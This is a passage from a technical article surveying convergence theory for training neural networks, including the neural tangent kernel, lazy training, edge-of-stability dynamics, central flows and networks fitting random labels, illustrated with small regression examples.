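where the second term penalises any difference between h and what the first layer actually computes. In a larger network, every layer has such variables for every training example. The method works backwards from the last layer, and each update is close to a linear regression.

Earlier proofs showed only that block coordinate descent reaches stationary points. Akiyama proves that it can make the loss as small as desired, for any number of layers. Before training, the method adjusts the weight matrices after the first layer so that none of them stretches or shrinks any direction too much, and small steps then keep them that way. In the stacked model, this would keep v away from zero, which would prevent training from stalling at the origin. Reaching a loss of 10⁻⁶ takes only about four times as many gradient computations as reaching 10⁻³.

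The conditions are strict, however. The activation must have at least some minimum positive slope everywhere, which excludes ReLU unless the network has extra connections that carry each layer's input past it. There must also be no more training examples than inputs, and no example may be a weighted sum of the others. A plain linear model can already fit such data exactly. With two inputs, the analyst could use at most two house sales. CIFAR-10 fails this condition because it has 50,000 training images and only 3,072 inputs per image. Akiyama notes that with more examples than inputs, an error remains at the first layer, and this error is small only if the data are favourable.

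The experiments meet the theorem's conditions, using 500 artificial examples with 600 inputs each. The loss fell steadily, as the theorem predicts. Without the initial adjustment of the weight matrices, the loss stalled at around 0.001, and the ReLU version failed to converge without the extra connections.

### Units that never switch on

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves that stochastic gradient descent, Adam and several related methods can miss the global minimum when training ReLU networks. The probability that they miss it approaches 1 as the networks grow in width or depth, whatever the step sizes.

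A ReLU unit in the first layer with one input computes max(0, wx + b). If wx + b is negative for every x in the data, the unit outputs zero on every example, and still does after any small change to w or b. The gradient with respect to w and b is therefore zero, so neither stochastic gradient descent nor Adam ever changes them, and the unit outputs zero on the data throughout training.

Idle units are common in small examples. If w and b start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution and x lies between −1 and 1, each unit has a 25 per cent chance of being idle. A layer of 10 such units has a 47 per cent chance of containing at least three idle ones, and a layer of 50 has a 99.99 per cent chance.

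Three idle units are enough for the proof. With one input, three working units can produce a narrow spike:

max(0, x − 0.4) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)

This spike is zero outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. If the model misprices a sale at x = 0.5 and no other sale lies in that range, adding a suitable multiple of the spike corrects the error without changing the estimate for any other sale. The idle units could have produced the spike, so the network's loss stays above the minimum possible for its size. Do and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for deep networks with any number of inputs.

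This argument works only if there is an error to correct, so the theorem assumes that even the best network of the given size has a loss above zero. It doesn't apply to the many large networks that can fit their training data exactly. The number of inputs also matters. With ten inputs between −1 and 1 and the same random start, the chance that a unit is idle over the whole range is less than one in 70,000, so a layer would need more than 200,000 units to contain three idle ones on average. Units that are idle only on the training examples are more common, and training can't change them either.

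A network can miss the lowest possible loss and still reach a low one. If 250 of the 1,000 units in the first layer are idle, the network is equivalent to one with 750. It can't match the best network with 1,000 working units, but the best one with 750 may be nearly as good. Do and colleagues stress that their result does not rule out successful training. If training does succeed in the cases they cover, it must do so by reaching a loss slightly above the lowest.

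The same mechanism can make every unit in a layer idle. The network then gives the same estimate for every house, and training can't fix this. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) uses this to prove that if the best estimate depends on the inputs at all, training fails to reach the lowest average error with a probability above zero. This is the average error on the source of the data, rather than the loss on the training examples. The result applies to fully connected networks of any size with ReLU or another activation that is flat over some interval.

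The theorem shows that this probability approaches 1 when the depth grows fast enough relative to the width, but it doesn't give the probability for a particular network. After the first hidden layer, a layer's inputs are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. If all the weights and constants that feed the layer are negative, it outputs zero. With two units per layer, there are six such numbers, and with a symmetric random start they are all negative with probability 1/64. In a network of 300 such layers, the chance that this happens at least once is about 99 per cent. With ten units per layer, there are 110 numbers, and the chance is below 10⁻³³ for each layer. An analyst would also notice a network that values every house the same, and could restart with new random weights.

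### When the target depends on the weights

All the theorems so far concern a fixed set of examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards as it acts, and it often has to estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there on. A reward one step later counts for a fraction γ of a reward now. Temporal-difference learning estimates values without waiting for all the later rewards to arrive. When the program moves from state s to state s′, the method changes the weights so that its estimate V(s) moves towards

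reward + γV(s′)

This target contains another of the model's estimates, so it shifts whenever the weights change. The update doesn't account for that shift, so it isn't gradient descent on any fixed loss, and the theorems above don't apply.

In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997), John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy studied linear models, whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features of the state. They proved that the weights converge with probability 1 if no feature is redundant, the step sizes shrink suitably and learning is on-policy. On-policy means that the program learns from states as often as it visits them under the behaviour it is evaluating. For the simplest version of the method, the error of the final estimates is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with those features, which is ten times when γ = 0.9.

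The on-policy condition is essential. Suppose two states have estimated values w and 2w, and every reward is zero, so the correct w is 0. If the program learns only from moves from the first state to the second, with a discount factor of 0.9, each update changes w by the step size times (0.9 × 2w − w). With a step size of 0.1, w grows by 8 per cent per update and reaches about 2,200 times its starting value after 100 updates. On-policy learning would also include updates at the second state, which pull w back toward 0.

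For nonlinear models, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found an example that diverges even on-policy. They constructed the model for this purpose, so it gives no indication of how often deep networks diverge, but it rules out a convergence theorem for nonlinear models in general. There are three states in a ring, numbered 0, 1 and 2. At each step the program either stays where it is or moves to the previous state, with equal probability. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of every state is zero. The model has a single weight r, and a version of it with specific numbers estimates the value of state k as

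V(k) = e^(0.05r) × cos(2πk/3 − √3r/2)

As r increases, the three estimates swing between positive and negative and slowly grow in magnitude. The correct values are all zero, which the estimates approach as r falls. But with γ = 0.9, the average update increases r whatever its starting value, because each state's target is slightly ahead of its estimate in the cycle. The estimates therefore move away from the correct values, growing by 44 per cent with each full cycle.

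## Very wide networks that train like linear models

If a deep network is wide enough, ordinary gradient descent provably reaches a global minimum. Each weight then moves so little during training that the network's outputs change almost like a linear model's, so the argument for least squares applies.

### Expanding a network around its starting weights

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, and θ₀ for the random starting weights. To first order in the change of the weights,

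f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f lists how fast the output rises as each weight grows. Apart from the fixed starting output, the right-hand side is a linear model. Its inputs, usually called features, are the numbers in ∇f(x; θ₀), and its weights are the changes θ − θ₀. The estimate can still be a curved function of floor area, because the features are.

Let r list the residuals, meaning the output minus the correct answer for each of n training examples. Take half the sum of their squares as the loss, and make the steps infinitely small, so that training runs in continuous time. If J is a table with one row ∇f(xᵢ; θ) per example, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr, and the weights change at the rate −Jᵀr. The outputs change at J times that rate, which gives

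dr/dt = −K r, with K = JJᵀ

The matrix K is the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j is ∇f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xⱼ), which measures how much a step that corrects the output on one example also changes the output on the other.

This equation holds exactly for any smooth network, but K usually changes with the weights. In a linear model, K is XXᵀ, which never changes. If a network's K were also constant, the residual along each eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would shrink as e^(−λt), and the loss would fall exponentially to zero as long as every eigenvalue was positive. The loss can fall exponentially even if K changes. It changes at the rate −rᵀKr, so it falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt) if the smallest eigenvalue of K never drops below some positive λ.

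Similar houses slow training here, as correlated inputs do in a linear model. For two houses, if K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.99 off it, the average of their errors decays at rate 1.99 and the difference at rate 0.01. If the houses had identical inputs but different prices, one eigenvalue would be zero and training could not fit both prices. K also has zero eigenvalues whenever there are more examples than weights. With 300 sales and three weights, at least 297 eigenvalues are zero, so the linear price model can't fit every sale.

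### Why a wide network's kernel stays still

The stacked model shows what width does. Give it m pairs of weights instead of one:

price = (u₁v₁ + … + uₘvₘ) × area / √m

Suppose the network trains on a single house with area 1 and price 1, and all the weights start as standard normal draws. K is then the sum of the squared weights divided by m, which starts close to 2 when m is large. During continuous training, K² − 4 × output²/m stays constant. If K starts at 2 and the output goes from 0 to 1, K ends at 2.83 with one pair, 2.01 with 100 pairs and 2.0001 with 10,000.

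With 10,000 pairs of weights, each weight changes by only about 0.005, compared with a typical size of 1. The output still goes from 0 to 1 because the 20,000 small changes all move it in the same direction.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved a general version for fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activations. As the hidden layers become infinitely wide, K at the random start approaches a fixed matrix, which depends on the training inputs, the depth, the activation and the variance of the starting weights. In the same limit, K stays equal to this matrix for any fixed length of training. They also proved that the matrix has only positive eigenvalues if the network has at least one hidden layer, the activation isn't a polynomial, and the inputs are distinct and of equal length. Lee and colleagues (2019) made the link to linear models explicit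 by showing that a sufficiently wide network's outputs follow those of its first-order expansion.

Even in this limit, a second run doesn't give the same model. Write k(x) for the kernel values between a new house x and the training houses. After long training, the estimate for the new house is

f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀)

where f₀(x) is the output on the new house before training, f₀ lists the starting outputs on the training houses, and y lists their prices. Two runs have the same K but different random starting outputs. They therefore agree on every past sale and usually disagree on the next house. Smaller starting outputs reduce the disagreement.

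### The widths that the proofs need

Jacot and colleagues' theorem assumes infinite width and covers only a fixed length of training. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that it therefore doesn't establish convergence to a global minimum. They prove such convergence at finite width, for smooth activations, squared error and gradient descent on the full training set. They show that K starts close to its infinite-width value and that the weights then move too little to change K much. With a suitable step size, the loss shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at every step.

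For a fully connected network with H hidden layers and n training examples, the proof by Du and colleagues requires a width of at least a constant times 2^(O(H)) × n⁴/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix K. The exponential factor arises because a small error in K at the first layer can grow by a constant factor at each later layer. In a residual network, which adds each layer's input to its output, the error grows by a factor of only about 1 + 1/H per layer, so it stays bounded and the exponential factor disappears. The n⁴ factor remains, and for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 it alone comes to about 6 × 10¹⁸ units in every layer. Du and colleagues describe extending the analysis to networks as narrow as those people use as an important open problem.

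*A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, 2018) covers ReLU networks and stochastic gradient descent. It assumes that training inputs are at least a distance δ apart and requires a width polynomial in n, the depth and 1/δ. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song prove that near a random start, the squared gradient norm is at least a fixed multiple of the loss, so there are no stationary points with nonzero loss in that region. Training with random batches still converges exponentially because some setting of the weights fits every example. The gradient of every batch is zero at that setting, so the fluctuations between batches die out as training approaches it.

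This is consistent with Blum and Rivest's hardness result and the theorem about idle ReLU units, because neither applies to a wide enough network. The hardness result concerns a network of three units, and the theorem assumes that even the best weights leave some error.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their polynomials are large, mostly because of worst-case handling of the corner in ReLU, and they did not try to reduce them. When they trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, they found that the gradient stayed large enough for its direction to lower the loss. In practice, weights often move further than the theorem allows, so the loss landscape seems to stay favourable beyond the region where anyone has proved that it is.

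### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach called this behaviour lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018). A model is lazy when it trains like its first-order expansion around its initial parameters. The paper showed that multiplying the output by a large enough factor makes almost any model lazy if its output starts near zero, so width isn't essential.

One example is the stacked model with a single pair of weights, whose output is α × u × v and which starts at u = 1 and v = 0. Fitting a price of 1 raises K from 1 to 2.24 when α = 1, but by only 0.02 per cent when α = 100. With the larger α, this two-weight model therefore has the same guarantee of fast training as an enormously wide network. The guarantee depends on the scale of the output, and does little to explain what makes deep networks useful.

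The main objection is that a lazy network hardly learns any features. The numbers in ∇f(x; θ₀) come from the random start, before training has used any prices, and training only decides how much weight to give them. Jacot and colleagues add that the lower layers still contribute to the fit, because the change in each hidden unit shrinks as the width grows but the changes add up to a real effect on the output. The features themselves stay almost the same throughout training.

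If practical networks trained like linear models, the corresponding kernel models would match their accuracy. Akiyama notes that trained networks often outperform kernel methods, including those built on the neural tangent kernel. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora and colleagues report that the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network classified about 77 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. This was roughly 6 percentage points lower than the corresponding trained network with batch normalisation and similar aids switched off. The gap suggests that the trained network did something its linearised version couldn't. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also cite a learning guarantee for three-layer residual networks that provably no kernel method can match.

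The theorems guarantee a low training loss for networks that behave like kernel models, which the most successful networks apparently don't. They show that non-convexity alone needn't prevent training from succeeding, but that doesn't help someone who must vouch for a network outside the lazy regime.

### Convergence under added noise

Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, drop the requirement that the weights stay near their start. They rely on the weaker condition above, that the smallest eigenvalue of K stays positive, and they use random noise to maintain it. In their version of training, the weights follow

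dθ = −∇L dt − (1/β)Λθ dt + √(2/β) dw

The first term is gradient descent on the loss L, the second pulls the weights towards zero, and the third adds random noise. A larger β means less noise. The matrix Λ sets the strength of the pull on each weight so that, without the loss, the weights would keep their starting distribution.

With the loss included, the long-run distribution is the starting distribution multiplied by e^(−βL) and rescaled. By the second law, the distribution of the weights can only get closer to this long-run distribution as training proceeds. Tsipory and colleagues use this to bound how far the weights' distribution can be from the starting distribution at any time. As a result, an event that was extremely unlikely at the start stays unlikely, even if individual weights travel a long way.

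The proof has to rule out a small lowest eigenvalue of K. At the start of training, the probability of one is roughly e^(−m/n) for a network of width m, ignoring constants and logarithms. Later in training, the bound on this probability weakens to roughly e^(−m/(βn)), so the width has to exceed βn. When it does, the expected loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on the noise.

It falls to a floor above zero, because the noise keeps disturbing the weights. With standard scaling, the floor is proportional to n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deeper networks. For the floor to be small, β must exceed n or n² respectively, so the width must exceed n² or n³.

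| Proof | Network | Width required | For 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep, ReLU | n²⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Du and colleagues | deep, smooth | n⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Tsipory and colleagues | deep, smooth | n³ | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tsipory and colleagues | one hidden layer, smooth | n² | 2.5 billion |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms, and the effects of depth and of how distinct the examples are. The figure n²⁴ comes from Tsipory and colleagues' reading of the earlier proof. Du and colleagues put the figure at n³⁰.

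Even 2.5 billion units is far too many. With 3,072 inputs per image, such a network would have nearly 8 trillion weights to fit 50,000 images. An earlier proof by Song and colleagues, listed by Tsipory and colleagues, needs fewer units for a network with one hidden layer. Its required width is n^(5/3) divided by the number of inputs, where n is the number of training images. For CIFAR-10 this is about 22,000 units, ignoring constant factors. That width is practical, but the proof keeps the weights close to their initial values.

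More noise would allow a smaller width, but Tsipory and colleagues argue that β must grow at least as fast as n for the theorem to cover arbitrary labels. If there were enough noise that β grew more slowly, a separate theorem implies that the training error would be close to the error on new data. New random labels can't be predicted, so with random labels the training error would also be high.

The theorem also assumes squared error, an activation that is bounded in the last hidden layer (such as tanh), and noise that is simpler than the noise from random batches. For one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues can remove the floor by switching the noise off after a set time. Under further conditions, including few inputs compared with √n, the loss then goes to zero with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

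Their proof doesn't require the network to stay in the lazy regime, but it doesn't show that the network leaves it. To test this, they trained a network with one hidden layer at several noise levels and compared the table J during training with J at the start. Under noise, the direction of J changed substantially, which wouldn't happen in a lazy network. But noise can change features without improving them. The guarantee still depends on a property of K inherited from the random start, and Tsipory and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be poorly suited to training that depends on creating new features from the labels.

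### Infinitely wide networks that change their features

Under a different scaling, called the mean-field scaling, features keep changing at any width. In the stacked model with m pairs, this means dividing the sum by m instead of √m and making the steps m times larger to compensate. If K starts at 2 in suitable units and the output starts at zero, fitting the house raises K by 41 per cent, whether there are 100 pairs or 10,000. A pair that starts at u = v = 1 ends with both values at about 1.55.

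Since the output is now an average over units, one can describe a network with one hidden layer by the distribution of its units' weights and let the number of units go to infinity. The output is linear in this distribution, so an equal mixture of two distributions gives the average of their outputs. The squared error is therefore convex in the distribution, although it isn't convex in the weights.

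Gradient descent can get stuck despite the convexity, because it can only move units and can't mix distributions freely. The stacked model, for example, gets stuck when every pair is at u = v = 0.

Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) show in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* that training can't converge to such a point if the starting distribution covers the whole space of weights. Suppose training in the stacked model approached the state with every pair at zero. The residual would approach −1, and a pair at u = v = 0.1 would grow roughly as e^t, reaching about 15 after five units of time. A starting distribution that covers the whole space always includes pairs that grow like this, so the distribution can't settle at zero.

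Their general proof shows that a similar escape region exists for every distribution that isn't a global minimum. Earlier proofs of this kind mainly covered ReLU and networks with a single output and a bounded activation. Petit and colleagues extend the argument to GELU and similar activations, to networks with several outputs, and to a single attention layer, a component of language models. Each case has its own technical conditions.

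The theorem shows that if the distribution of the weights converges, its limit is a global minimum, but Petit and colleagues don't prove that it converges. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to work out how long to train, and it applies to a network with infinitely many units. Tsipory and colleagues report that the available bounds on the difference between a finite network and its infinite limit typically grow exponentially with training time, and that mean-field results are largely confined to two or three layers.

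Their own method doesn't fill the gap. Under mean-field scaling, it would require β to exceed n times the width and the width to exceed βn, and no network can satisfy both conditions.

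## A vision transformer trained outside the textbook conditions

The proofs so far either choose a step size that suits the curvature or keep the weights in a region where the curvature stays limited. Ordinary training often does neither. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a run that repeatedly breaks these conditions and still succeeds.

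### The run

The network is a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and combines information across them with attention layers. It learns to sort 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs into four classes. The loss is the squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each step uses the gradient over all 1,000 images and a fixed step size of 0.01, so on a quadratic loss training would converge only if the sharpness were below 2/0.01 = 200.

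The sharpness climbs at first, reaching 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then start to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, and the loss soon rises. On a quadratic loss the swings would keep growing forever, as they did in the linear regression at a step size of 0.21.

In the transformer, the sharpness suddenly drops below 200, even though the step size hasn't changed. The swings shrink and the loss falls again. Then the sharpness slowly rises and the cycle repeats. At about step 3,600, the curvature in a second direction also reaches 200, and from then on the weights oscillate along both directions. The loss fluctuates over short stretches but declines over the whole run.

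In 2021, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found that full-batch gradient descent on neural networks typically ends up in it.

### Why the sharpness falls

A quadratic approximation of the loss predicts the oscillation but not the recovery, which appears only with one more term. Write w̄ for the middle of the oscillation, q for the sharpest direction, x for the current displacement along it and S for the sharpness. Then

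∇L(w̄ + xq) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xSq + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second moves the weights back across the valley and changes sign with x. The third contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so every step also moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the sharpness fastest. Damian, Nichani and Lee described this mechanism in *Self-Stabilization* (2023). A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so ∇S is zero and nothing stops the swings.

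Doubling the swing quadruples this push, so the push is negligible while the swings are small and strong once they are large. This is why the sharpness rises slowly and drops fast.

The stacked model, with loss ½(uv − 1)², shows the same effect. A step of size η multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²e², where e = uv − 1 is the error. Among the best fits, a smaller gap between u² and v² means a lower sharpness, so every oscillation lowers the sharpness of the best fit around which the run oscillates. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20. A run from u = 4.5, v = 0.23 starts with an error of 0.035, close to a best fit with a sharpness of about 20.3. The error flips sign at each step and grows to about 0.21 after some 80 steps. By then the sharpness has fallen to 20. The oscillations then shrink, and the run ends at a best fit with a sharpness of about 19.7.

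The correction can also come too late. The diverging run described earlier used the same step size and started at u = 10, v = 0.11, where the sharpness is about five times the limit.

The stacked model goes through this cycle only once, because nothing raises its sharpness again near a best fit. In the transformer, training keeps raising the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues take that rise as given, and nobody has a general theory of why it happens.

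### Averaging out the oscillation

The individual swings are hard to follow, especially when several directions oscillate at once and affect each other. Cohen and colleagues therefore model the average path of the weights with a differential equation they call a central flow.

With one oscillating direction, the derivation takes two steps. The first is to average the gradient over the swings. The displacement x averages zero, so the second term in the expansion disappears, but x² has a positive average σ². If one unit of time stands for one training step, the average path follows

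dw/dt = −η(∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w))

The second step is to find σ². In experiments the sharpness hovers around 2/η, so they require the flow to hold it exactly there. Only one value does so:

σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/‖∇S‖²

At this value, the downward push from the swings cancels the upward push from training. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. When several directions reach the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and a small optimisation problem determines its entries.

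The derivation of the flow assumes that the sharpness stays near 2/η, so the flow doesn't explain this from first principles. It does describe the path that the weights take under this constraint. They move along the edge of the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and the flow removes the part of the gradient that would carry them over the edge.

A larger step size then moves the weights faster and also confines them to a flatter region. Doubling it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the limit on curvature from 200 to 100, so training follows a different path and may end with a different model.

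The flow also gives a smoothed loss curve. The average loss is roughly the loss on the flow plus the total variance of the swings divided by the step size η. At a step size of 0.01, a variance of 0.0001 adds 0.01 to the average loss.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss on the flow never rises, even while the network's loss rises and falls. Their theorem is about the flow, which only experiments connect to the network.

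### How closely the flow tracks real training

In the transformer run, the weights stay close to the central flow throughout. Once the sharpness reaches 200, they drift far from the path that infinitely small steps would follow. Later, the weights oscillate along three directions at once. The swings look erratic, but the flow predicts their average size along each direction.

Cohen and colleagues derived flows for gradient descent, RMSProp (Adam without momentum), and a simpler version of RMSProp that uses one step size for all the weights. They tested these flows on six kinds of network trained on small data sets, three on CIFAR-10 photographs and three on sorting short sequences of numbers. In most settings, the flow closely matched the smoothed loss curve.

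The flow also showed an effect of RMSProp's oscillation that is not apparent from the update rule. The oscillation pushes RMSProp towards flatter regions, as it does in gradient descent. With this push removed, the flow entered sharper regions, took smaller steps and lowered the loss more slowly. So the oscillation speeds up RMSProp, whereas in gradient descent the same push slows the fall in the loss at any given point.

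The match gets worse under several conditions:

- The step size is large.
- The network contains ReLU or other functions with corners.
- The loss is cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes and is the usual choice for classifiers.
- A very large spike knocks the run off course.

At very large step sizes, the real run sometimes diverges halfway through, but the flow never does, so an analyst can't use the flow to predict divergence.

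Calculating the flow also takes more computation than the training run it predicts, so it isn't a practical way to avoid training. For every training step, the program takes four small steps along the flow, and for each of these it recomputes the sharpest directions and several third derivatives. It also needs the training data and the run's own early weights. Cohen and colleagues offer the flow as a tool for understanding optimisers.

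Early in the run, before the sharpness reaches 200, the measured distance between gradient descent and its version with infinitely small steps stays small. Theory can't explain even this part of the run, because the known bounds on that distance grow exponentially with time.

### Later models of the same regime

The central flow smooths away the first overshoot of the sharpness and the loss spikes that come with it. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, keeps them by giving the size of the swings its own equation. The model tracks the centre of the oscillation, its direction and its half-length x. The centre follows the average of the gradients at the two ends, the direction turns towards the sharpest one, and the half-length obeys

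dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x

Here one training step takes η units of time. At a step size of 0.02 and a sharpness of 105, x grows by about 10 per cent per step. As x grows, the centre moves towards lower sharpness until the sharpness falls below the limit of 100 and x shrinks. The sharpness therefore returns to the limit without a constraint holding it there.

Based on the model, starting with a larger x should soften the first spikes, because the push towards flatter regions sets in sooner and the sharpness has less time to overshoot.

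A step of Edge Flow takes about three times as much computation as a step of gradient descent, but far less than a step of the central flow. Marion reports that Edge Flow tracks gradient descent at least as closely as the earlier models do. The derivation leaves out some higher-order effects, and the exact conditions under which it holds are an open question.

Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, connect the central flow with their own earlier model, which treats two successive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod. They derive both from a function of two settings w and w′ that Litman introduced in 2026:

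L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/2η

At each of its stationary points, either w and w′ are the same stationary point of the loss, or gradient descent alternates between them forever, as it did in the linear regression at a step size of 0.2.

The weights flip from side to side at every step, the size of the swings rises and falls over many steps, and their centre drifts more slowly still. The rod model averages over only the flips, while the central flow also averages over the rise and fall. Regis and Chewi also derive central flows for momentum and Adam, which the original work didn't cover. The evidence that these flows track real networks is again experimental.

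### Random batches

All of these flows describe training with the full gradient. A random batch has its own curvature, which can be well above the average. Suppose the linear regression on four house sales keeps b fixed at its best value and trains only w, on one random sale at a time. The curvature is 16 for the smallest and largest houses and 4 for the other two, so the average is 10. At a step size of 0.15, full-batch training converges, because each step multiplies the error in w by −0.5. With single sales, the factor is −1.4 or 0.4 with equal probability, so the average squared error in w grows by at least 6 per cent per step.

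Random batches should therefore lower the limit on the sharpness of the full loss. Andreyev and Beneventano found this in deep networks in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024). The average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient hovers around 2/η, and the sharpness of the full loss settles below that value. Cohen and colleagues also note that random batches strengthen the pull towards flat regions.

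They doubt that a central flow for this case would be easy to find. With random steps, there may be no single path around which the weights oscillate. An equation might still predict the loss curve or the network's outputs, even if it can't predict the weights.

### Changing a single weight

A central flow starts from the weights of the run it predicts. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how much a slight difference in those weights matters. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with random batches of 128 images. At a chosen step they copied the network, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both to the end.

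Both copies got the same batches in the same order, with the same random alterations to the images, and the hardware used deterministic arithmetic. When no weights were changed, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference at the end came from changing the weights.

Kwok and colleagues compared the finished networks by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring how much the training loss rose along the way. This rise is called the barrier. In the stacked model, the barrier between the best fits at u = v = 1 and u = v = −1 is ½.

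At the start of training, perturbing the weights by 0.01 per cent of their size was enough to produce a large barrier. Changing a single weight out of about a million by that relative amount was also enough. This change is smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces between runs, so fixing the random seed may not be enough to reproduce a run.

The sensitivity fades quickly. The same small changes caused much lower barriers when made 0.5 per cent of the way through training, after 125 steps. Past the halfway point, only changes about 10 per cent as large as the initial weights produced any barrier.

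The stacked model has a simple version of this. With small steps, a run starting from u = 1 ends near u = v = 1 if v starts at −0.999, and near u = v = −1 if v starts at −1.001. Once both weights are close to 1, a change of 0.002 doesn't affect which valley the run ends in.

In the stacked model, the two valleys give the same estimates. A barrier between copies of a deep network could be equally harmless if the copies had learned the same units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as they could, but the barriers didn't shrink. Copies with higher barriers between them also differed more in the outputs of their last hidden block. The copies therefore seem to have learned different functions, although a better matching method might still lower the barriers. Their test accuracy hardly differed, staying between 88 and 90 per cent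 across all the settings tested on CIFAR-10.

The network was less sensitive when it was wider and had fewer layers, or when its step size rose more gradually at the start of training. Combining the two changes helped further but didn't remove the barriers. The researchers suggest that the wider network may be closer to the lazy regime. The paper contradicts itself on batch size, since its main text reports that larger batches make training more stable, while its appendix reports higher barriers with them.

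Networks already trained on another task were much less sensitive. A 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and then on CIFAR-10 showed barriers of 0.00 for changes of up to 1 per cent. So runs can stay in the same valley even when their weights move apart. A change of 0.001 per cent at the start of the second training left the weights of the two copies 39.4 apart, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart.

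More prior training didn't always help. On two of the five tasks tested with the language model BERT, the version with the most prior training had the highest barriers. The researchers speculate that this version had fitted its original data too closely.

This is consistent with the accuracy of the central flow, which follows one run from its own early weights, but a run with slightly different starting weights may need a new calculation. For the transformer, Cohen and colleagues could calculate the smoothed loss and the size of the swings over thousands of steps, under conditions where training on a quadratic loss would have diverged. But they had no theorem guaranteeing that the real run would stay near the calculated path, and no condition they could check beforehand to rule out divergence.

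## Networks that fit random labels

Training loss measures only how well a network fits the examples it trained on. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how little a low training loss can indicate about performance on new examples. They gave each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 a random label from the ten classes, so an image of a frog might be labeled a truck. They trained four standard networks on these labels with the same settings as for the true labels, without penalizing large weights or using other methods to reduce overfitting.

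| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

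All four networks also fitted every training image when trained on the true labels. On new images, the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time.

A larger Inception network fitted 95 per cent of random labels on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. When trained on the true labels, it classified 60 per cent of new photographs correctly. On CIFAR-10, networks even fitted images of pure noise. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor, so easy training is no evidence that a network will classify new images correctly.

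The usual methods of reducing overfitting don't explain the difference. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised small Inception's test accuracy only from 85.8 to 89.1 per cent. Even with such a penalty and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the ImageNet network still fitted 91 per cent of random labels. AlexNet, however, failed to fit the random labels when trained with the penalty.

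Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with only 2n + d weights can match any n labels on distinct examples with d inputs each. The first layer projects the examples onto a line and places a threshold just below each one. The first example on the line then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so each label in turn determines one output weight. For the CIFAR-10 images in the experiment, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, the network would need about 102,000 weights.

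A network trained on random labels may still learn something about images. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) reports that when training also alters the images at random, most layers learn useful features and only the last layers fit the labels. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a probe attached to the inner layers predicted true labels better than the network did. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) examines whether separately trained networks agree on new images. Such agreement would be a counterpart to generalisation when the labels have no right answers.

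### Why capacity can't explain the difference

Traditional generalisation bounds depend on how much a kind of model could fit. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples for which models of that kind can match every possible set of yes-or-no labels. Rademacher complexity measures how closely, on average, the best model of that kind matches random yes-or-no labels. It is 1 if a perfect match is always possible.

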